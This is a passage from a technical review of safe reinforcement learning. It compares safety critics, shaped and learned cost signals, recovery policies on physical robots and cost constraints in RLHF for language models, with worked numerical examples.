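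Most of the variation came from pre-training. The researchers pre-trained four safety policies for the cart and used each in three runs. One had no failures in any run, while another had more than 25 in its worst run. In every failed cart episode, the safety policy was already in control when the cart failed, so the agent had detected the danger too late. In a typical case, the critics' estimates had differed sharply beforehand, which suggests that pre-training had rarely covered those states. Switching to the safety policy earlier eliminated failures on the cart but kept it from reaching many goals.

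Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues also explain why a critic can underestimate risk near the boundary between recoverable and unrecoverable states. One of their critics estimates how many steps the safety policy needs to reach a safe region. That number is finite in a recoverable state and infinite in an unrecoverable state next to it. Because a neural network's output changes smoothly, the critic's estimate for the unrecoverable state is much too low. They therefore added a measure of how close the system is to its limits, so their results are weaker evidence for critics that learn from an indicator alone.

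*Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) presents an algorithm that learns from whether the next state is safe, without discounting violations. It estimates the long-run factor by which each step multiplies the probability that the agent has stayed safe. If that factor is 0.99, the agent has about a 55% chance of staying safe for 60 steps, and if it is 1, the agent can stay safe indefinitely. One part of the algorithm chooses emergency actions to make the factor as large as possible, and another pursues the task.

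They tested it on a grid with 22 safe cells and on a simplified version of Safety-Gymnasium's car task with 169 safe states, using 100 runs of each. The learned policies had a violation probability of exactly zero over 60 decisions and usually reached the goal. Two earlier methods had high violation rates and reached the goal less often. One of them, RESPO, estimates the probability of a future violation, as a safety critic does.

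Both environments include a shield action that blocks any move into an unsafe state, so a policy that always uses it can't violate the constraint. The earlier methods had the same action but didn't learn to rely on it, which counts in the new algorithm's favour. But Lin and colleagues tested the policies only with exploration switched off and didn't count violations during training. Their safety guarantee applies to the policy that learning approaches in the limit and assumes that some emergency action keeps the agent safe in every state. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also works on planning with imagined trajectories.

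## Experiments that make the cost signal more informative

A safety critic learns to predict violations from an unchanged indicator cost, whereas other methods change the cost signal itself. Some assign a cost before the agent reaches a hazard, and others infer a cost for each step when the only feedback is a label for a long segment of behaviour. In simulation, these changes often reduce violations, usually with some loss of reward. Few of the experiments change only the signal, so interpreting their results requires knowing what else changed.

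### Charging the agent for every approach

*AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) started from the failure of CPO and the Lagrangian version of PPO to reach an average cost of 0 in Safety Gym when the cost limit was 0. With a limit of 0.5, both brought their average cost down to about 0.5 per episode.

The first experiment kept the cost and lowered the limit below zero. No policy can meet a negative limit, so CPO stays permanently in the mode where it ignores reward. At a limit of −0.1, CPO had almost no violations, and at −1 it had none, but its reward fell sharply. The Lagrangian method did no better than it had with a limit of 0.

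They then kept the algorithms and changed the cost to

$$c(s_t)=\max\big(0,\;d(s_{t-1})-d(s_t)\big)$$

where d is the distance from the robot to the nearest constraint, such as a hazard. A robot that moves from 80 to 70 centimetres away pays for 10 centimetres, and one that stays put or retreats pays nothing. CPO quickly reached zero violations under this dense cost, at the expense of reward. The Lagrangian method ended with almost no violations and a satisfactory reward. With a limit of 0, the dense cost forbids any approach to the nearest hazard. CPO puts the limit before reward, while a finite Lagrange multiplier still allows a trade between the two, which may explain the difference.

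He and colleagues also tried two variants. One drops the maximum, so that retreating from a hazard earns a negative cost. Neither algorithm reached zero violations with it, because negative costs make a limit of zero meaningless in most situations. Without discounting, the changes in distance cancel out:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(d(s_{t-1})-d(s_t)\big)=d(s_0)-d(s_T)$$

A robot that starts 80 centimetres from the nearest hazard, drives through it and finishes 80 centimetres away has a total cost of 0.

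The other variant sets the cost to 1 if the distance shrinks or stays the same and to 0 if it grows. CPO had no violations and the Lagrangian method almost none, but both earned very little reward, probably in part because a robot incurs a cost even when it stands still. This cost is binary but equals 1 at a large share of steps, so a binary cost isn't necessarily sparse.

*AutoCost* presents this as a remedy for indicator costs, but its appendix defines the cost of a hazard as the robot's depth inside it. Only the pillar cost is binary, with a value of 1 on contact and 0 otherwise. The hazard experiments therefore compare a cost that is zero everywhere outside the hazard with one that can be nonzero there, rather than a binary cost with a graded one.

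### Searching for an added cost

Since no hand-made cost gave both zero violations and good reward, He and colleagues automated the design of the cost. They keep the original cost and add a second one, computed by a neural network with only 41 parameters. The network's inputs are eight lidar readings that show how close hazards or pillars are, and its output lies between 0 and 1.

An evolutionary search sets the 41 numbers:

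1. It creates 50 random candidate costs.
2. It trains one CPO agent and one Lagrangian agent with each candidate, with the limit at 0.
3. It ranks the candidates by how much of the original cost the trained agents still incur, and keeps the best 10%. If more than 10% of the candidates led to zero violations, it picks among those by reward.
4. It makes new candidates by adding random noise to the survivors or rescaling them, and repeats the process.

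No candidate in the first generation led to zero violations, but more and more did in later generations. The search took about 54 hours, compared with about four for an ordinary training run on the same task. It used only the Point robot on a goal task with hazards. He and colleagues then tested the zero-violation candidate with the highest reward, unchanged, in other environments.

With the added cost, CPO and the Lagrangian method both reached zero violations with the Point robot on goal and pushing tasks, with hazards and with pillars. Neither did so without it. Both also reached zero violations with the Car robot. With the four-legged Doggo, only the Lagrangian method succeeded, because CPO never learned the task with either cost. The added cost lowered reward for both algorithms. Each comparison used five runs and the same settings with and without the added cost, so it isolates the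 effect of the signal better than most work in this area.

A map of the added cost shows a ring of positive values around the hazard, much like a safety margin, so the researchers compared it with margins they had set by hand. The largest margin they describe, labelled "3x", also led to zero violations, but the cost found by the search led to much more reward. They suggest this is because the search selects among safe candidates by reward. A hand-tuned margin has one adjustable number, while the search had 41 and many training runs to set them, so the comparison doesn't show that a margin is the wrong shape.

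Removing the original cost and training on the added one alone still led to far fewer violations than training on the original alone, but the agents no longer reached zero. The added cost seems to act as a warning, while the original marks the violation itself.

The network's last step is a sigmoid function, whose output is always above 0, so the combined cost can never meet a limit of 0. In training, it stayed above that limit for both algorithms. Some of the benefit may come from this constant pressure to reduce cost, which resembles the effect of a negative limit on CPO. He and colleagues acknowledge that their cost is tied to Safety Gym's sensors and to the two algorithms used in the search, and they recommend a new search for new settings.

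### Measuring unsafe decisions around a state

The Northeastern University paper on task-level properties penalises the robot for what its policy would do nearby, whereas a margin penalises it for where it is. The designer writes safety properties, each of which names a region of states and the actions that are unsafe there. For example, the designer might specify that driving forward at full speed is unsafe whenever the front sensor reads between 10 and 30 centimetres. The violation value is the share of the region in which the current policy would choose an unsafe action, so it is 0.3 if the policy would drive forward at full speed in 30% of the region.

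Software for verifying neural networks can calculate the exact share of a region's states in which the policy makes an unsafe choice, but the problem is NP-complete and the calculation is too slow to repeat throughout training. The paper's method therefore estimates the share by sampling. When the robot enters a region that a property covers, the program draws random states from the region, runs the policy network on each and counts the unsafe choices. The robot doesn't have to visit those states or crash in them, because the program queries only the policy.

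*Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same estimate for robots that navigate without a map. The agent maximises its reward minus a penalty, which can be either the ordinary cost or the violation value.

Standard statistics give the accuracy of such an estimate. If v is the true share and v̂ the share among m independent random states, Hoeffding's inequality gives

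$$\mathbb{P}\big(|\hat v-v|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$$

With 100 samples, the estimate is within 0.14 of the true share with 95% probability. Getting within 0.05 takes 738 samples, however many sensors the robot has. This accuracy is enough for a training penalty but is weak proof of safety. By the same calculation as for 100 clean episodes, almost 3% of the region could still be unsafe even if all 100 sampled decisions are safe. The estimate also weights every state in the region equally, although the robot may spend most of its time in the unsafe 3%.

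### Cost functions drafted by a language model

Someone still has to write the safety properties or choose the inputs for the search. *E2CFD* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses a large language model for much of this work. The researchers give the model a description of the task and the safety requirement, along with the code for the original reward and cost, and prompt it for new cost functions. They also add some quick, imperfect functions of their own. A program discards code with syntax errors, and a person discards functions that plainly contradict the requirement.

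Each remaining function then trains an agent for a short time. The language model also writes a scoring function to rate how well each agent did. The normalised scores s_i become the weights in a combined cost,

$$f=\sum_i s_i f_i$$

so functions that led to better behaviour count for more. The language model receives the best combination so far and drafts new functions, and the process repeats.

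Wang and colleagues tested this on one Safety Gym task, in which the Point robot drives to a goal past hazards that never move. Each agent trained for a million steps, with three runs per method. The table shows how the result depends on when the method evaluates its candidates and on which of two machine-written scoring functions it uses:

| Method | Episodes that reach the goal | Hazard exposures per episode | Training time relative to PPO |
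|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no safety cost | 100% | 0.220 | 1.00 |
| Late evaluation, first scoring function | 100% | 0.000 | 1.60 |
| Early evaluation, first scoring function | 100% | 0.023 | 1.08 |
| Late evaluation, second scoring function | 87% | 0.013 | 1.79 |
| Early evaluation, second scoring function | 100% | 0.039 | 1.11 |

Early evaluation cut training time by about a third but slightly reduced safety. With late evaluation, changing the scoring function lowered the share of completed episodes by 13 percentage points, so the method still depends on a design choice, although that choice is now automated.

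Wang and colleagues also compared the method with five constrained algorithms. When the average cost was limited to 10, the method had the lowest cost. When the limit was 0, its average cost was the closest to zero. CPO had a better spread of costs across episodes at that limit, but it did very badly at the task.

These results are weak evidence about the cost signal alone, because the training method changed along with it. The constrained algorithms received the original cost and a limit, whereas ordinary PPO received the new cost as a penalty in its reward. The hazards also never moved, so a cost function could work by describing one particular room. Ray and colleagues rejected penalties of a fixed size like this one, although here the language model's scores determine the size.

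The machine-assisted cost was competitive with the two best cost functions that the researchers wrote by hand, and it took less trial and error. Wang and colleagues report that the language model often misses some requirements, so they keep the human check.

### Raising recorded costs where data are thin

An agent that learns offline, from a fixed set of recorded data, can't test whether a rarely recorded action is safe. Cho and Sun (2024), in *Sparsity-based Safety Conservatism for Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning*, respond by inflating the recorded costs of rare events before training starts. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they use

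$$C^*(s,a)=C(s,a)\Big(1+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}\Big)$$

where n is the number of times the pair appears in the data and α sets the strength. With α = 1, the cost of an action recorded once doubles, and the cost of one recorded 100 times rises by 10%.

Counting doesn't work for continuous states, because the same state almost never occurs twice. Cho and Sun instead group the recorded states into clusters and measure each cluster's spread around its centre. States in widely spread clusters get a larger weight. To calculate the weights, the method applies a softmax to the spreads in each training batch, multiplies the results by the batch size, and raises any weight below 1 to 1. In a batch of two states with standardised spreads of 1 and −1, the softmax gives 0.88 and 0.12. Doubling these gives 1.76 and 0.24, so the final weights are 1.76 and 1.

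The experiments all use the same learning algorithm, COptiDICE, and vary only how it inflates costs. COptiDICE estimates a policy's cost from recorded data without running the policy. Its existing cautious version searches for a pessimistic estimate during training, which takes extra computation. On random problems with 50 states and four actions, over ten runs, the new weights did about as well as the cautious version and needed less computation. On a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, they earned more reward than the cautious version. They also beat a single constant multiplier tuned by trial and error to keep the cost within the limit. That last result suggests that it matters where the costs rise, as well as by how much. The paper lists four continuous environments in its set-up but gives results only for the cart.

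Multiplying an indicator cost by a weight has no effect when the cost is 0. If the data contain one visit to the top of a staircase and the robot happened not to fall, the recorded cost there stays 0 however large the weight. The method makes a recorded violation count for more in a region with little data, but it can't assign a cost to a hazard that never produced a recorded violation. An added penalty for sparse data could do that, although it would also penalize the agent for harmless states that are merely unfamiliar.

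### Inferring costs from labelled segments

Sometimes even a step-by-step indicator is unavailable. For example, it is easier for a person to label a stretch of driving unsafe than to mark every unsafe moment in it. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) studies this case, assuming that the designer knows the cost limit but not the cost. An evaluator, either a person or a program, sees a complete run and then labels each segment of k steps, marking it unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state.

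One could estimate the probability that each step is safe, multiply these to get the probability that the segment is safe, and fit the result to the labels. But a product of many such numbers collapses towards zero. For 100 steps that are each 95% likely to be safe, it is 0.95^100 ≈ 0.006, and training becomes unstable. The method, RLSF, gives every state the label of its segment instead and trains an ordinary classifier on single states. The ideal classifier's estimate is

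$$\hat p=\frac{N_{\text{safe}}}{N_{\text{safe}}+N_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

where N_safe and N_unsafe are the numbers of times that the state and action occur in safe and unsafe segments. The inferred cost is 1 if this estimate is below one half and 0 otherwise.

An unsafe state occurs only in unsafe segments, so its inferred cost is always 1. A safe state may also get a cost of 1 if it occurs mostly in unsafe segments. The inferred cost is therefore never lower than the true cost, and Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy within the limit under the inferred cost is also within the true limit. The proof assumes feedback on every state and an ideal classifier, which in practice is approximated by a neural network.

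To save the evaluator's time, RLSF collects labels only when a run contains enough states that do not appear in any labelled run. It needs fewer labels as the agent settles into familiar behaviour. An ordinary Lagrangian method trains the policy on the inferred costs. Chirra and colleagues report results close to those obtained with a known cost on several Safety-Gymnasium tasks and in driving simulations. They also reused the learned cost to train a robot with a different body from scratch, without new labels.

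### Dividing the blame for a rejected run

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) assumes that the agent knows neither the cost nor the limit. Each label indicates only whether the run has been acceptable so far, and a run that becomes unacceptable stays that way, so the method has to infer which steps made it unacceptable.

A network with a memory of the run so far gives each step a factor between 0 and 1. The product of the factors is the estimated probability that the run is still acceptable, and training fits this product to the labels. A step's cost is the negative logarithm of its factor. For example, if four steps have factors of 0.99, 0.98, 0.5 and 0.99, the product is 0.48 and the costs are 0.01, 0.02, 0.69 and 0.01, so the third step receives nearly all of the cost.

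In TraCeS, the designer chooses what share of runs must be acceptable, 90% in most of the experiments. TraCeS replaces this requirement with a limit on the average total inferred cost per run, −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105, which any constrained algorithm can use. This limit is stricter. If 95% of runs have an estimated probability of 1 of being acceptable and the other 5% have 0.01, the average probability is about 0.95, which meets the target. But each run in the 5% has a cost of −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6, so the average cost is 0.05 × 4.6 = 0.23, more than twice the limit.

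The tests used 12 simulated tasks with eight runs each. The labels were based on an ordinary indicator cost with a limit of 25 on its total. For eight of the tasks, the table shows reward, cost and, for the two methods that learn from labels, the number of labelled runs. The reference method, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, is given the true indicator and the limit.

| Task | True indicator | RLSF | TraCeS |
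|---|---|---|---|
| Point, circle 1 | 46.6; 21.5 | 41.9; 1.6; 3,244 | 43.2; 16.2; 5,830 |
| Point, circle 2 | 41.7; 29.1 | 39.9; 2.6; 3,422 | 41.1; 19.8; 5,465 |
| Car, circle 1 | 18.3; 23.5 | 14.3; 33.8; 7,479 | 17.4; 11.3; 4,005 |
| Car, circle 2 | 16.2; 28.3 | 13.7; 20.2; 7,601 | 15.2; 11.9; 4,341 |
| Ant | 3,313; 14.4 | 2,221; 5.8; 9,036 | 2,885; 19.5; 4,657 |
| Half-cheetah | 3,008; 2.1 | 2,469; 0.5; 4,349 | 2,373; 22.4; 2,749 |
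| Hopper | 1,046; 29.1 | 1,578; 20.4; 6,690 | 1,611; 17.1; 2,993 |
| Walker | 2,682; 10.3 | 2,798; 0.3; 15,227 | 2,211; 24.1; 5,735 |

TraCeS kept its average cost below 25 on all 12 tasks, and RLSF did so on seven of the eight that its software supports. TraCeS needed fewer labelled runs than RLSF on six of those eight. Low and colleagues gave both methods the same kind of label, based on the total cost so far. RLSF was designed for labels that show whether a segment contains any unsafe state, so these results may understate what it can do.

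In the main tests, each labelled run had a label every 20 steps, or every five on the shorter tasks, so a run of 1,000 steps had 50 labels. An evaluator could supply these by marking roughly when the run became unacceptable, but that is still more information than a single verdict on the whole run. The label counts also cover only the runs used to retrain the estimator, which had already learned from a separate set of recorded data. Without that earlier training, TraCeS still met the limit on all four tasks tested, but usually earned less reward.

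TraCeS met the cost limit on two of four tasks when given 5,000 labelled runs, with one label at the end of each. It exceeded the limit on the other two, with an average cost of 26.6 on one and 50.8 on the half-cheetah. Labels on whole runs can therefore be enough to meet the limit, but not reliably.

Reducing the number of labelled runs harmed results less. With 1,000 labelled runs per training run, TraCeS met the limit on all 12 tasks, while a simpler method that estimates a limit and a cost for each step did so on two. TraCeS chooses which runs to label based on how uncertain its estimate of their total cost is. When the researchers chose runs at random instead, TraCeS broke the limit on two tasks.

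Low and colleagues also made some of the labels wrong. They describe the method as robust to error rates of up to 10%, and it stayed within the limit at that rate on three of four tasks. On the hopper, however, the average cost rose from 18 to 34 with only 5% of labels wrong.

In one small test, a human evaluator labelled whether the half-cheetah fell within 150 steps. Reward was switched off, and each of three training runs used 100 labelled trajectories. TraCeS did best but still fell in 10 of 30 test episodes, compared with 15 for RLSF and 20 for the simpler method. Thirty episodes per method are too few to tell whether TraCeS is better than RLSF.

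TraCeS and the reference method train the policy with the same algorithm, so the experiments also offer a recent comparison of an indicator cost with a dense, learned one. The reference method, which uses the true indicator, exceeded the limit on five of the 12 tasks. TraCeS exceeded it on none but earned less reward on 11. The lower costs could come from either of two other differences between the methods. TraCeS aims for 90% of runs to be acceptable, while the reference method aims for an average cost of at most 25, and the TraCeS policy also receives a summary of the run so far.

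The learned cost also means something different from the indicator. It tends to peak when the number of violations crosses 25, because that is when the label changes. The agent learns to avoid the violation that makes the run unacceptable, while earlier violations may add little cost. This suits a designer who accepts 25 violations, but not one who wants to prevent every violation.

### A doorway beside a hazard

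The main objection to dense costs is that they can forbid safe behaviour. Suppose a robot starts 100 centimetres from a hazard and can reach its goal only through a doorway 30 centimetres from the hazard's edge. Going through the doorway is safe, so an indicator cost stays at 0 throughout.

Going through the doorway adds 70 to the cost for approaching the nearest constraint, one for each centimetre of approach, so a limit of 0 rules out the trip. Raising the limit to 70 allows it, but also allows a robot that starts 60 centimetres from the hazard to drive straight into it, at a cost of only 60. No limit on this cost alone can allow the safe trip and rule out the collision. Keeping the indicator as a separate constraint would rule out the collision, but going through the doorway would still add 70 to the approach cost.

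Subtracting the cost added during an approach when the robot moves away again would solve part of the problem. A designer could do this by adding the signed change in distance to the indicator. Without discounting, a trip that ended as far from the hazard as it began would then have a total cost of zero unless the robot entered the hazard. He et al. used the signed change as the whole cost, so their negative result doesn't rule out this combination. Discounting would make the cancellation incomplete, since at γ = 0.99 an equal reduction 50 steps later offsets only 61% of the original cost.

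The paper relies on its search to avoid overcautious costs. Among candidates with zero violations, the search prefers the one with the most reward, so a cost that discouraged the robot from using a useful doorway would tend not to be selected. But this works only if the training rooms have doorways. The network's inputs also describe only the hazards or pillars, so it has to assign the same cost 30 centimetres from a hazard whether the robot is passing through a doorway or crossing open floor.

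The violation value handles the doorway better because it falls to zero once the policy chooses safe actions throughout the region, even if the robot still passes close to the hazard. But this depends on the designer specifying the safety property correctly. If the property declares all forward movement unsafe within 40 centimetres of a hazard, the robot can't use the doorway without a penalty. More samples would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the property. The human check in *E2CFD* could catch such a mistake in a machine-written cost if the person reading the code knows about the doorway.

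Learning from labels avoids a hand-written distance rule but can make a similar error. Suppose the robot passes through the doorway 100 times early in training and, on 60 of those passes, hits the hazard later in the same segment. RLSF then estimates that the doorway is safe with probability 0.4 and gives it a cost of 1. If the robot makes another 100 passes and hits the hazard after only 20, the estimate rises to 120/200 = 0.6 and the cost returns to 0. But the initial cost of 1 gives the robot a reason to avoid the doorway, and RLSF doesn't request labels for runs through familiar states, so this correction may never happen.

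Chirra and colleagues acknowledge this kind of error and expect it to shrink with more data or shorter segments. But more data from the same clumsy policy would leave the estimate at about 0.4, and their analysis guarantees zero error only when each segment is a single step. RLSF's average costs on the Point tasks were 1.6 and 2.6, against a limit of 25, as one would expect if its inferred costs were too high.

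TraCeS should be less prone to this, because a step gets little blame if similar steps are also common in acceptable runs. Forty safe passes through the doorway would reduce the blame it receives, and most of the blame would go to the collision. This depends on the labels being close enough together to separate the doorway from the collision. When Low and colleagues spaced the labels 100 steps apart instead of 20, the walker's reward fell from 1,657 to 1,380 and its average cost rose from 22.6 to 28.0. They suggest that the estimator could no longer distinguish the steps that caused a violation from those that came before it.

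Low and colleagues also extend the objection to hand-written costs in general. A car may have to leave its lane to avoid a pothole, which is acceptable at low speed but not at high speed on a clear road, so a fixed penalty for time outside the lane will sometimes be wrong. An evaluator can judge the whole manoeuvre in context. Their 12 benchmark tasks don't test this advantage, because the labels came from a fixed indicator and a fixed limit, and the human evaluator only had to notice whether the robot fell over.

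## Evidence from physical robots and language-model training

Nearly all the experiments so far ran in simulators, which can detect exactly when a violation occurs and reset afterwards. On a physical robot, a violation can break something, and a person may have to step in before training can continue. A violation during language-model training has minor consequences, but no sensor can detect it, because whether a reply is harmful is a matter of judgement.

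### A separate policy for recovery

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) divides the agent into two policies. The task policy pursues reward and ignores safety, while the recovery policy only tries to get the agent out of danger. A safety critic like the one Srinivasan and colleagues use gives early warning of danger and determines which policy is in control. The researchers chose an indicator cost because it is easier to provide than a graded one.

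Before the agent attempts the task, the critic and the recovery policy learn from recorded steps that include violations. For the navigation tasks, the researchers produced these by starting the agent at random positions and steering it into the nearest obstacle. Once the task begins, the task policy proposes an action at each step, and the agent follows the rule

$$a=\begin{cases}a_{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q(s,a_{\text{task}})\le\varepsilon\\ a_{\text{rec}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

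where Q is the critic's estimate of the discounted risk. Both policies and the critic keep learning from the results.

The recovery policy has two versions. One learns directly which action has the lowest estimated risk, and the other plans several steps ahead with a learned model of the environment.

When the recovery policy takes over, the task policy learns as if the agent had carried out the task policy's proposed action. Suppose the task policy proposes driving at a wall and the recovery policy backs the robot away. If the record showed only the backing away, the task policy wouldn't learn that proposing to drive at the wall doesn't bring the robot closer to its goal, and might keep proposing it. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed a block-lifting task.

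The discount factor limits how early the recovery policy can take over. On the physical robot, the discount factor was 0.55 and the risk threshold was 0.05. A collision that is certain to happen in five steps has a value of 0.55^5 ≈ 0.0503, just above the threshold, while one six steps away has a value of 0.028. If the critic is accurate, the recovery policy therefore takes over at most five steps before a collision. A higher discount factor gives an earlier warning, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that raising it too far spread high risk estimates over so many states that the critic could hardly distinguish safe states from unsafe ones.

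The six simulated tasks were two open navigation tasks, two mazes (one seen only through camera images) and two tasks in which a gripper lifts a block without toplling its neighbours. The researchers compared Recovery RL with an unconstrained algorithm and five methods that train a single policy for both reward and safety, using ten runs each. They added 1 to each method's total successes and total violations during training, then divided successes by violations to get its score. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method, though on the block tasks only the version that plans ahead achieved this.

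This score doesn't show how much safer a method is. An agent with 29 successes and 9 violations scores 30/10 = 3, while one with 89 successes and the same 9 violations scores 90/10 = 9.

### Trials on a surgical robot

The physical trials used a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot. Guided by images from an overhead camera, the robot had to bring the tip of its arm within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. Over three runs per method, Recovery RL scored three times higher than the better of two alternatives, an unconstrained algorithm and a Lagrangian method. It also did better than both on a second task, where the arm had to avoid an invisible zone. The paper plots violations as curves without giving totals, so the threefold gain can't be converted into a failure rate.

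In the simulated block task without a moving obstacle, the recovery policy was already in control at 95% to 98% of violations. The critic had flagged the danger, but the recovery policy couldn't avoid it. Thananjeyan and colleagues call this encouraging, because the same warning could be used to call in a human supervisor. On the physical obstacle task, however, the recovery policy was in control at 0% of violations. The critic rated the task policy's action as acceptable before every violation, so a supervisor who relied on it would have had no warning at that moment.

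The method also shifts some violations to before training, when the critic's data is recorded. The physical robot's critic learned from 6,000 recorded steps, 649 of which contained a violating state, and the training curves don't include these. A robot may need far fewer recorded steps, and so fewer violations. In the simulated block task, performance remained good when the researchers cut the recorded data from 20,000 steps to 1,000, which would include only about 18 violating steps at the original proportion. Performance fell sharply with fewer than 1,000 steps.

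### Counting violations during training

*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) extends Recovery RL and reports the number of violations on a physical robot. The robot's arm learns to pick up a USB connector and insert it into a motherboard slot without entering forbidden regions or pressing too hard. The cost is again 0 or 1, based on force thresholds, forbidden regions or human annotations of failures.

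Their critic estimates the risk of an action and how much evidence supports the estimate. For each state and action, the network outputs four numbers, m, ν, α and β, from which the method calculates

$$\text{risk}=\sigma(m),\qquad \text{uncertainty}=\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and ν measures the strength of the evidence. The recovery policy takes over if either result reaches its threshold. For the USB task, the thresholds were 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for uncertainty. Suppose an action has an estimated risk of 0.3, with β = 1 and α = 3. If ν = 5, the uncertainty is 0.1 and the robot carries out the action. If ν = 0.5, the uncertainty is 1 and the recovery policy takes over, although the estimated risk is the same.

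Each method trained on the robot in three separate three-hour sessions. The table shows the average number of violations per session and the success rate of the final policies:

| Method | Violations per session | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Learning with demonstrations, no safety method | 56 | 71% |
| Soft actor-critic, no safety method | 49 | 61% |
| Soft actor-critic with a constraint penalty | 37 | 70% |
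| Recovery policy with an ordinary critic | 35 | 68% |
| Recovery policy with the new critic, risk only | 32 | 66% |
| Recovery policy with the new critic, risk and uncertainty | 15 | 83% |

The last two rows differ only in whether uncertainty can trigger a recovery, so comparing them isolates the effect of this rule, though each row covers only three sessions. The rule also reduced violations in both simulated tasks, from 234 to 154 and from 360 to 310. Without it, the new critic was hardly better than an ordinary one, so most of the gain seems to come from intervening where the critic has little evidence.

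Fifteen violations in three hours is still an average of one every 12 minutes. The count also excludes earlier failures, including 50 failed runs that the researchers used to set the thresholds.

Shithil and Liu tested each final policy 50 times but reported only its success rate, so the violation rate after training is unknown. By the 3/N rule, even 50 tests of one policy without a violation would only rule out violation rates above about 6%. Three hours without a violation under a fixed policy would rule out rates above about one violation an hour.

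Shithil and Liu also tested the critic with distracting objects and a different cable layout. It recognised 57% of unsafe runs, compared with 82% under familiar conditions, but still did better than the other critics in the test. They don't claim a formal guarantee.

### Other robot studies

Other recent robot studies report less about how often violations occur. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (2025) tests a general-purpose robot policy on a physical air-hockey table. A safety layer converts the policy's proposed joint velocities into safe ones, much as Dalal and colleagues' layer corrects actions. In the tests, the robot kept to its constraints with the layer but violated them heavily without it, even though the policy had learned from safe expert demonstrations. Without the layer, the violations also grew with further training. The result supports setting limits at each step when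 the designer can supply a layer that enforces them.

*SLAC* (2025) first trains a robot in simulation with a reward that penalises collisions, excessive force, large actions and abrupt changes of action. Learning on the real robot then starts from the resulting set of behaviours. The penalties give a denser signal than a collision indicator, but the designer has to choose fixed values for them, and nothing explicitly limits the amount of unsafe behaviour.

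*SafeDojo* (2026) tested a policy trained with a learned model of the world on five tasks with physical arms. The policy had the highest average task success (76%) and safe success (70%) of the methods compared, though the researchers advise caution because they ran few trials. *SafeExplorer* (2026), another recovery method, reduced falls in a simulated four-legged robot but leaves hardware tests to future work.

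All the physical trials described here took place under experimental conditions. None provides violation rates for robots in everyday use.

### Separate judgements of help and harm

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two replies to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and a language model learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. The language model is the policy and the prompt is the starting state. An episode is usually a single reply with a single cost, so limiting the total cost of an episode is largely the same as limiting the cost at each step. The main choice is between limiting the average cost across replies and limiting the cost of every reply.

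Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, were the first to combine this training with a constraint on cost. Their annotators label a reply safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, then rank replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. A reply that explains how to commit a crime can therefore rank as both more helpful and more harmful than another reply.

A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings, while a cost model learns from both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. The cost model minimises

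$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(C(y_w,x)-C(y_l,x))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(s_wC(y_w,x))+\log\sigma(s_lC(y_l,x))\big]$$

where C is the learned cost, x is the prompt, y_w is the more harmful reply and y_l the less harmful one. The label s is +1 for a harmful reply and −1 for a harmless one.

The first term ranks the replies, and the labels determine which costs are above zero. Suppose two replies are safe but one is slightly worse. Costs of 3 and 2 rank them correctly, and costs of −2 and −3 do so by the same margin, so the first term is 0.31 in both cases. The label terms add 5.18 in the first case and 0.18 in the second, so training pushes both costs below zero. The resulting cost is graded, with zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe.

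Dai and colleagues would ideally require C ≤ 0 for every reply, which is an almost-sure limit. Because this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they limit the average instead:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[C(y,x)\big]+d\le0$$

A larger d makes the limit stricter. They adjust a Lagrange multiplier during training, as in the robot experiments.

The researchers applied the method in three rounds to Alpaca-7B, an early open model with seven billion parameters. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's replies to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human evaluators also found the final model more helpful. From the second round onwards, the researchers also searched for prompts that made the model misbehave and added them to the data, so the improvement isn't due to the constraint alone.

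The team also trained models with seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. Extreme penalties sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness, and moderate ones still did worse than the adjustable multiplier. In another test, the team replaced the cost model with the output of a safety classifier, which reduced harm much less. This suggests that the rankings add useful information to the safe-or-unsafe labels. However, the classifier's output is also graded, so the test doesn't compare the learned cost with a binary indicator.

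### Harmless replies that offset harmful ones

The learned cost can be negative, so a very safe reply can offset a harmful one in the average. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, one reply has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero even though the second reply is unsafe.

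A model can meet a limit on average cost while failing on every prompt of a rare type. Suppose 1% of prompts ask about poisons, and the model always gives a harmful answer with a cost of 20. If every other reply has a cost of −1, the average is 0.2 − 0.99 = −0.79, which satisfies the limit. If prompts about poisons rise to 10% after release, the average becomes 2 − 0.9 = 1.1, and the same model breaks the limit.

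An indicator cost is never negative, so it would prevent the compensation, and its average would be the share of harmful replies. But a 1% limit on that share would still allow the model to fail on every prompt about poisons. A separate limit for each category would reveal this failure if the designer had thought of the category and had enough prompts to test it.

Peng and colleagues keep the graded cost but replace C with max(0, C). The two replies in their example then have costs of 0 and 5, and their average of 2.5 exceeds the limit. Like an indicator, the new cost is never negative, so limiting its average to zero is equivalent to requiring every reply to meet the limit.

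Their algorithm, RePO, divides each training batch into safe and unsafe replies. It trains on reward alone for the safe ones. For the unsafe ones, it uses

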